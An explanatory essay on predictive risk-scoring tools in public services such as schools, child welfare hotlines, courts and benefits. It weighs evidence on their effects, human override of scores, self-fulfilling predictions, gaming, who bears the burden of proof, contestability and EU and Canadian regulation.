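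Among 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence as suggesting "weak or null effects". That may be right, but the study can't rule out a gain of five points, which would be large for something as cheap as a label. It also can't show what happened to pupils with much lower scores, or whether teachers would have found the same pupils without a model.

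Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could choose pupils just as well using only facts about their schools and districts, assuming that help works about equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. Five schools account for 10% of all the state's dropouts. They also found that white pupils with a predicted graduation chance of about 35% and non-white pupils with one of about 60% actually graduated at the same rate, 80%. A school that helped pupils in order, starting with the lowest predicted chances, would reach the white pupils first.

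Randomised trials of similar systems have been discouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which about half of 73 schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or pupils with low grades. A smaller trial in 41 schools had similar results after two years. Neither trial ran long enough to measure the effect on graduation for most pupils.

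The best result in education comes from MAAPS, a programme in which universities used student data to guide advising. Liu and colleagues report that in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, the programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the programme worked there, but students also received extra advising, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from prediction.

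A university could separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the advising by giving some students the same extra advising without using predictions to guide it. If that raised the graduation rate by six percentage points and the full programme raised it by seven, the predictions would account for one point. The university might then be better off spending the analytics budget on more advisers.

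### Whether staff can correct the tool

A Swiss pilot tested software that recommended a job programme for each unemployed person. The software estimated which programme would help that person most, so it did not mistake high risk for a large benefit. The pilot randomly gave some caseworkers access to the recommendations, but Liu and colleagues report that these caseworkers largely ignored them. A trial like this measures the effect of offering advice, which can be close to zero even when the advice is good. For example, if caseworkers follow 5% of recommendations, and following one raises a person's chance of finding a job by ten percentage points, the average gain is only half a percentage point.

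Judges in Virginia receive risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges used the scores less over time, and they were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. A model's designer might call that leniency an error, while a judge might think youth is a reason for mercy even though it predicts reoffending.

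Agencies often present this freedom to disagree as a safeguard, because a person can catch the tool's mistakes. The best evidence for this comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault caused the child welfare tool to show some call workers the wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova report that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

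Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues then studied four years of the county's decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the county had screened reports by score alone, the share screened in would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was nine points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool missed. The county never screened by score alone, though, so the study compares real decisions with a hypothetical policy. The smaller gap also doesn't show that the workers chose the right families.

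Ben Green doubts that such oversight can be relied on. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people often cannot do what these policies require. They follow a tool's bad advice, reject its good advice and struggle to judge its accuracy. Requiring human review can then make a faulty tool seem safe and leave front-line staff to take the blame for its mistakes.

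These findings are compatible, because workers can override wrong scores at a higher rate than right ones and still increase the total number of errors. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and workers override half of the wrong scores and a tenth of the right ones. They correct 50 errors but introduce 90, so the total rises from 100 to 140. In this example, review would reduce errors only if workers overrode fewer than one in 18 of the right scores.

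Evidence from courts gives Green some support. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the score made commissioners better at knowing when to overrule it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a model that only predicted what New York judges would do, yet did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves. One reason is that judges depart from their own usual practice in ways that don't help. They also tend to give the current charge too much weight, releasing risky people accused of minor offences and treating safer people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

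Allegheny's workers could look up a family's records themselves, which may have helped them notice when a score didn't fit. An agency shouldn't assume that its own staff can do the same. Before launch, it can give them practice cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, and count both the errors they fix and the ones they add. In real cases, staff will also need enough time, information and authority to disagree with the score.

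### Why accuracy after launch can mislead

Once a tool is in use, its predictions change what happens to people, so its accuracy partly reflects those changes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a model can harm patients and still predict well, and they call such models harmful self-fulfilling prophecies.

Suppose a hospital has always given patients in groups A and B the same treatment. A model trained on its records correctly predicts that 60% of group A and 20% of group B will die. The hospital decides that treatment is wasted on group A and withholds it, and the group's death rate rises to 80%. Another hospital with identical patients uses the same model to give group A extra care, which cuts the group's death rate to 30%.

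| | Before the model | Treatment withheld from group A | Extra care for group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in group A, of 100 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Deaths in group B, of 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Judged by AUC, the model looks better at the hospital where it leads to 20 more deaths and worse at the one where it saves 30 lives. A manager who tracked only AUC would therefore keep using it at the first hospital and stop using it at the second.

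Calibration is off at both hospitals, because 60% is no longer the right figure for group A. But the usual response, retraining on recent data, would teach the first hospital's model to predict 80%. The model would then be perfectly calibrated, and its prediction would seem to prove that these patients can't be saved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also showed that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for decisions, because it can't have changed the outcomes it predicts.

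This is harder to notice than the opposite mistake, as Zezulka and Genin explain in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*. If doctors gave less care to the pneumonia patients with asthma in the earlier example, more would die than the model predicted, and the doctors would notice. But when officials give up on people a model rates as high risk, the predictions come true.

Zezulka and Genin illustrate this with job training. Their earlier analysis of Swiss records found that people at high risk of long-term unemployment had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to benefit most. If an employment service gave its best places to people with better prospects, it would keep the others out of work and so make its own forecasts come true.

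An agency can avoid this trap by tracking deaths, injuries or months out of work as well as accuracy, and by keeping a comparison group after launch. For example, it could hide the score in a random tenth of cases while the software still records it. If outcomes are no better in the cases where the score is shown, the tool isn't helping, whatever its AUC. Withholding the score is easiest to justify while the benefit is uncertain, and would be wrong once there is good evidence that the tool saves lives.

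### When people adapt to the score

People who know what a tool rewards may change their behaviour or their records to suit it. Zezulka and Genin mention borrowers who open new lines of credit to improve their credit scores. If this raises their scores without making them more likely to repay, the scores predict repayment less accurately.

A formula for allocating donated kidneys can create a bad incentive. In the 2000s, US transplant officials considered giving priority according to "life years from transplant", the extra years a patient was expected to live with a new kidney. They eventually rejected the idea after objections that it was unfair to older patients and hard to understand. Because the score was the difference between two predictions, a patient could also have raised it by getting sicker. Suppose a patient is expected to live 12 years with a transplant and five without, a gain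 of seven. If neglecting treatment cut those figures to 11.5 and four, the gain would rise to 7.5, and the patient could move up the list.

Few patients would knowingly take that risk. Smaller adjustments are more likely, such as a clinic choosing the most favourable day for a blood test that counts towards a score. Staff who know which answers on a form will get a client a place can similarly adjust what they enter. Facts such as age are hard to manipulate, but relying on them leaves people with no way to improve their scores.

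A short trial may miss all of this, because people need time to learn how a score works. Before launch, the agency can ask which inputs someone could change without changing the real risk, and who would gain by doing so. After launch, it can look for sudden clusters of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. Such a cluster would also undermine comparisons between cases on either side of the threshold, because the people who managed to cross it may differ from those who didn't.

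## Decide whether to build the tool and who must prove its worth

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a fraud detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before realising that over 90% of its fraud flags were wrong. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, trace many failures in public agencies to the first stages of a project. Staff often put off hard questions about the data and the purpose until they have invested in an idea and are reluctant to consider others. The checks are therefore most useful before an agency builds or buys anything. But the answers will rarely all favour the same decision, so someone has to weigh them and decide.

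### Three sets of questions

Coston and colleagues propose a five-part protocol of open questions. Respondents must describe the decision, the target and the data, and give evidence that the predictors are linked to the outcome. In the last part, they weigh the expected benefits against the problems they have found.

Wang and colleagues offer a rubric of 27 questions, two to five for each of seven flaws they see in predictive tools. Developers can use it to find problems early, and campaigners and journalists can use it to challenge a vendor's claims.

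The *Situate AI Guidebook* is the most detailed. Kawakami and colleagues designed it with 32 people, including agency leaders, developers, front-line workers and community advocates. It has 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on running the tool after launch. A facilitator chooses the topics and attendees for a workshop, where participants can work from a shorter list of questions. Afterwards the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished tasks and the main counter-arguments. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments.

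| | Protocol | Rubric | Guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | People involved in adopting the tool, from developers to front-line staff and community members | Developers and the agency | Agency staff |
| When | Before building, and again as conditions change | Before deployment | Before building or buying, and again during development |
| What could stop the project | Possibly an independent review board | Unsatisfactory answers | A recommendation against it |
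| Tried on a real proposal | No, it is an outline | The paper reports no case | No, but the agencies were interested in pilots |

None of these procedures gives a particular person the power to say no. Wang and colleagues write that developers without satisfying answers should not be allowed to proceed, but don't say who would stop them. Kawakami and colleagues at first wanted every workshop to reach a consensus, but dropped this rule because participants thought it was impractical and unnecessary.

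In an interview, one developer described facing this problem when the agency's leaders wanted a model "to find fraud where there wasn't already suspicion of fraud". The developer's team expected many false alarms and more referrals than anyone could investigate, and tried to talk the leaders out of it. A workshop would give such a team a better chance to object, but the leaders could still overrule the team. Some front-line workers wanted to meet separately first and put their concerns in writing, because they would find it daunting to object in front of managers.

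Outside pressure has often stopped projects. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes how New Zealand's social development minister halted a model for predicting risks to children after seeing research that raised major concerns. In the Netherlands, civil rights groups sued the state over SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, and a court ruled against it in 2020. Oregon dropped a child welfare tool similar to Allegheny County's after critics reported racial bias in the Allegheny tool. An agency can create some of this pressure itself by giving an official outside the project the power to refuse funding, and by listing in advance the answers that would require the official to refuse.

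### A hotline proposal that should stop

Suppose a county wants a tool to score reports to its child abuse hotline. The first three answers below are adapted from examples by Coston and colleagues, and the last is invented.

| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| What benefit do we expect? | The tool will summarise records that screeners don't have time to read, and reveal dangers the caller didn't mention | Continue, and measure harm to children after dismissed reports |
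| Which predictors have a plausible link to harm? | An earlier finding of neglect may raise the risk, and regular care by a grandmother may lower it | Continue, but drop predictors that nobody can justify |
| How will future reports differ from past ones? | The records cover 2015 to 2020, but in mid-2019 the state began requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse | Fix this first |
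| What evidence shows that the problem exists? | In three years, 12 children came to serious harm after a screener dismissed a report, and in 11 cases the records contained no warning | Stop |

Developers can probably fix the problem in the third answer. If reports arrived at a steady rate, three-quarters of the records predate the new rule, so the developers should test the model separately on later reports.

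The fourth answer undermines the reason for the project. The county wanted the tool to find warnings in the records that screeners had missed, but in 11 of the 12 cases the records contained no such warnings. A more accurate or fairer model would have the same problem. The county might do better to look at what screeners ask callers.

A supporter could object that 12 cases are too few. If the records contained a warning in one of the 12, the true share of cases with a warning could plausibly be as high as 38%, so the review doesn't prove that the tool would be useless. The project therefore goes ahead if opponents have to prove that, but stops if the county has to show that the tool is likely to help.

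### The case for putting the burden on developers

Wang and colleagues think the burden of proof should fall on developers and the agencies that use their tools. They argue that the public has accepted predictive tools because of promises that they are accurate, fair and efficient, so a tool must at least be all three to be legitimate. In their view, seven flaws usually prevent this.

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
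2. The target may differ from what the decision maker cares about.
3. The people in the training data may differ from those the tool scores.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately.
5. Performance differs between groups, and technical corrections don't remove the causes.
6. People can't effectively contest the decisions.
7. People change their behaviour to get a better score.

The researchers looked for each flaw in eight widely used tools, making 56 judgements in all. They marked a flaw with a full circle if earlier research had found it in that tool, and with a half-circle if they relied on research into a similar tool or on their own analysis. The table counts the full circles and takes its descriptions from Wang and colleagues' online summary.

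| Tool | What it predicts | Decision | Flaws with direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-arrest or a missed court date | Release or bail before trial | 6 of 7 |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeat reports | Whether to investigate a family | 6 of 7 |
| HireVue | Success in a job | Whom to interview or hire | 3 of 7 |
| EAB Navigate | Staying enrolled or graduating | Which students to help | 2 of 7 |
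| Facebook's suicide prediction | An assessment of high suicide risk | Whether to request a welfare check | 2 of 7 |
| Optum ImpactPro | Health care costs | Who joins a care programme | 2 of 7 |
| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate | 1 of 7 |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure a life, and at what price | 0 of 7 |

Every flaw received at least a half-circle for every tool. Wang and colleagues argue that the flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building a predictive model, so new tools will probably have them too. They conclude that people should presume such tools illegitimate until the developer or agency answers each objection. Under this rule, a community group would not have to prove the same problems again for every new product.

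A presumption is weaker than a ban because a good enough answer can overcome it. In *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, written for a general audience, two of the four researchers ask for a "much higher" bar for new applications. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI for impossible tasks, still describes their argument as more sweeping than earlier work on whether AI systems function.

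### How well the argument holds up

COMPAS and the Allegheny tool account for 12 of the 22 full circles, which mark direct evidence. For the other six tools, only 10 of 42 judgements rest on direct evidence. Wang and colleagues say the half-circles reflect company secrecy and a shortage of research, not weak evidence. Secrecy is a good reason to demand evidence from a company, but it doesn't show that the company's tool has a particular flaw.

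The researchers also picked the eight tools from 47 candidates because they were consequential, widespread, still in use and well documented, so the sample isn't random. They drew their list of flaws partly from past controversies, several of which centred on COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, so it's unsurprising that these two match the list so well. On the other hand, choosing only tools still in use excluded those that had failed badly enough for someone to abandon them. The sample shows that serious problems occur in important tools, but it's a weak basis for a claim about the whole category.

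More seriously, the matrix records whether a flaw exists but not how much damage it does. Wang and colleagues say there will always be some mismatch between a target and the real goal, so finding one doesn't distinguish a bad tool from a good one. ImpactPro, the health care tool that predicted cost instead of illness, had a serious mismatch, but changing the target removed most of the resulting racial disparity. An agency needs to know whether the remaining flaw is large enough to change its decision.

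Wang and colleagues suggest repairs, such as studying the effects of interventions or using simpler models, but add that each one moves a tool slightly away from their definition of predictive optimization. This makes it harder to test their claim that the flaws are built into the category, because a tool that overcomes the flaws fits the category less well. Whether a repaired tool still fits the definition matters little in practice, and all four researchers later joined Liu and colleagues in looking for ways to connect prediction with intervention.

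People and fixed rules share many of the flaws of predictive tools. A screener also has to forecast harm from incomplete information, may treat racial groups differently and rarely has to explain a decision to the family. A written rule can be crude, and well-organised interest groups can get their members put on a priority list. Wang and colleagues accept these problems, but think rules make it easier for the public to debate the values behind a decision. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, for example, US officials put healthcare workers near the front partly to recognise the danger they had faced, which a ranking by risk of death would have ignored. This is a strong argument for published rules, but a weaker one for leaving a screener to decide alone.

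The researchers also concede that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting the system down, leaves the flaws in place or causes other serious harm. This matters for a hotline because someone has to choose which families to visit. If screeners protected more children with the score than without it, and no simpler method did as well, a county could justify using the tool despite its flaws, but the presumption would require the county to produce that comparison.

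### How much proof to demand

Wang and colleagues would ask for more justification for a predictive tool if a public body uses it, if people can't avoid it, if a mistake could do serious harm, or if it imposes a burden such as detention instead of offering an opportunity. They would ask for little from a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them an advert.

These distinctions can overlap. Private companies run the standardised tests that many US universities use for admission, but applicants usually have no alternative, so the companies have a kind of power that governments normally have. Job applicants can usually try another employer, but this protects them less if most employers buy the same software.

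A simple formula shows how the stakes affect the standard of proof. Let B be the benefit if the tool works, H the harm if it doesn't, and p the chance that it works. Using the tool is worthwhile on average if

p > H / (H + B)

This is the same trade-off as in choosing a threshold for flagging a case, except that the uncertainty is about the tool. The ratios below are invented.

| Use | Can people avoid it? | Harm if it fails, relative to benefit if it works | Required chance that it works |
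|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday adverts | Yes | 0.1 | 9% |
| Shortlisting job applicants | Sometimes | 1 | 50% |
| Jailing people before trial | No | 9 | 90% |

The formula doesn't determine who should choose the ratio. If the agency alone chooses it, the agency may underestimate the harm to the people it investigates or detains. The formula also treats harm and benefit as interchangeable, although many people would reject a policy that jailed harmless defendants to prevent crimes by others, however good the average result.

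A heavy burden of proof on new tools can also keep bad practices in place, because agencies have rarely had to show that their existing practices work. Before Allegheny County had a score, nobody required its screeners to show that their choices protected children. An agency should therefore measure its current decisions as carefully as those it would make with the tool.

The agency can also ask for proof in stages. Running a model silently on live cases doesn't change anyone's treatment, so it requires little evidence, though the data must be properly protected. A randomised trial requires a good reason to expect a benefit, and routine use should require results from the trial. Without these stages, a developer could never collect the evidence needed to meet the burden of proof.

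### The right to contest a decision

Even a tool that helps on average will make mistakes. Wang and colleagues think people need an explanation of the decision, access to the data about them, details of the model, and someone who can review their case and correct the decision. As far as they could tell, none of the eight tools did enough to provide these. Errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, but defendants can't change the information COMPAS uses. When a fault gave some Allegheny families the wrong scores, they didn't know and couldn't object.

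*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) gives two kinds of grounds for challenging a decision, one of which is wrong data. A lender's file might contain an old job, a duplicate debt or a court judgment against someone else with the same name. The paper recommends "what-if" access, which would let applicants try a limited set of other values. Someone whose file lists an old job could enter their current one and see whether the decision changes.

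The other ground is "predictive multiplicity", which means that equally accurate models disagree about the same person. If six of ten such models rejected an applicant and four accepted them, the applicant could fairly say that the result depended on the lender's choice of model. The paper recommends that institutions tell people how much the models disagreed in their own case.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when people have no effective way to object. According to Wang and colleagues, the Netherlands introduced a predictive algorithm in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. About 30,000 parents faced false accusations (nearly 35,000 according to later reporting on Amsterdam), and some families owed hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data, but the parents had no recourse. The prime minister and the entire cabinet eventually resigned.

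The algorithm was only one cause. It helped the tax authority choose whom to check, but officials decided how to treat those parents and applied harsh rules under which a family could lose its whole benefit over a small error. The parents needed both an explanation of the score and someone with the power to correct their records and cancel the debt.

Wang and colleagues argue that a proper appeals system would consume much of the money that automation is supposed to save. Staff would have to explain the model, provide the data and review complaints. The researchers give no cost figures, but the break-even point is easy to calculate:

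Break-even appeal rate = saving per decision / cost per appeal

If a tool saves $40 on each decision and an appeal costs $500, the saving disappears when 8% of people appeal. The agency keeps three-quarters of the saving if 2% appeal. Only the cost beyond what the agency would spend on complaints without the tool counts.

The argument is strongest against products sold as a way to remove people from the process. Upstart said that 73% of its loans were fully automated, and Velogica advertised human review of fewer than 5% of applications. The argument applies less to the Allegheny tool, which is supposed to improve a screener's decision, not replace it. Appeals are also harder to arrange at a hotline, because waiting for one could leave a child in danger. A county could still let families see and correct their records afterwards, and have an independent reviewer regularly check a sample of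 cases.

### Where the law puts the burden

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because of the word "solely", a developer might avoid the ban by adding other evidence.

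The Act classes many other uses as high-risk, including tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Providers of these tools must manage risks, use suitable data, document the tools, and make sure they are accurate enough and that people can oversee them. Public bodies must generally assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using such tools. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so an agency should check the current text of the law for the date.

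These duties put much of the burden on providers, as Wang and colleagues want. But a provider could meet them without showing that its tool leads to better decisions than existing practice. The list of high-risk uses also doesn't name child protection, so a hotline score might not be covered.

Canada's compulsory impact assessment comes closer to adjusting the burden to the stakes. A federal department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, including more human involvement. However, the department completes the assessment itself. The rule also applies only to federal bodies, and the provinces run most child welfare services. In the United States, Kawakami and colleagues wrote in 2024 that public agencies had no duty to document their early discussions about an AI tool.

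The British government has been supporting local authorities in using AI and other digital technology in children's social care. Bath, a family law barrister, evaluates this approach in *Predictive AI in children's social care* and calls for a pause before going further. A pause would shift the burden of proof to the government and local authorities, who would have to make the case for predictive tools before more families were scored.
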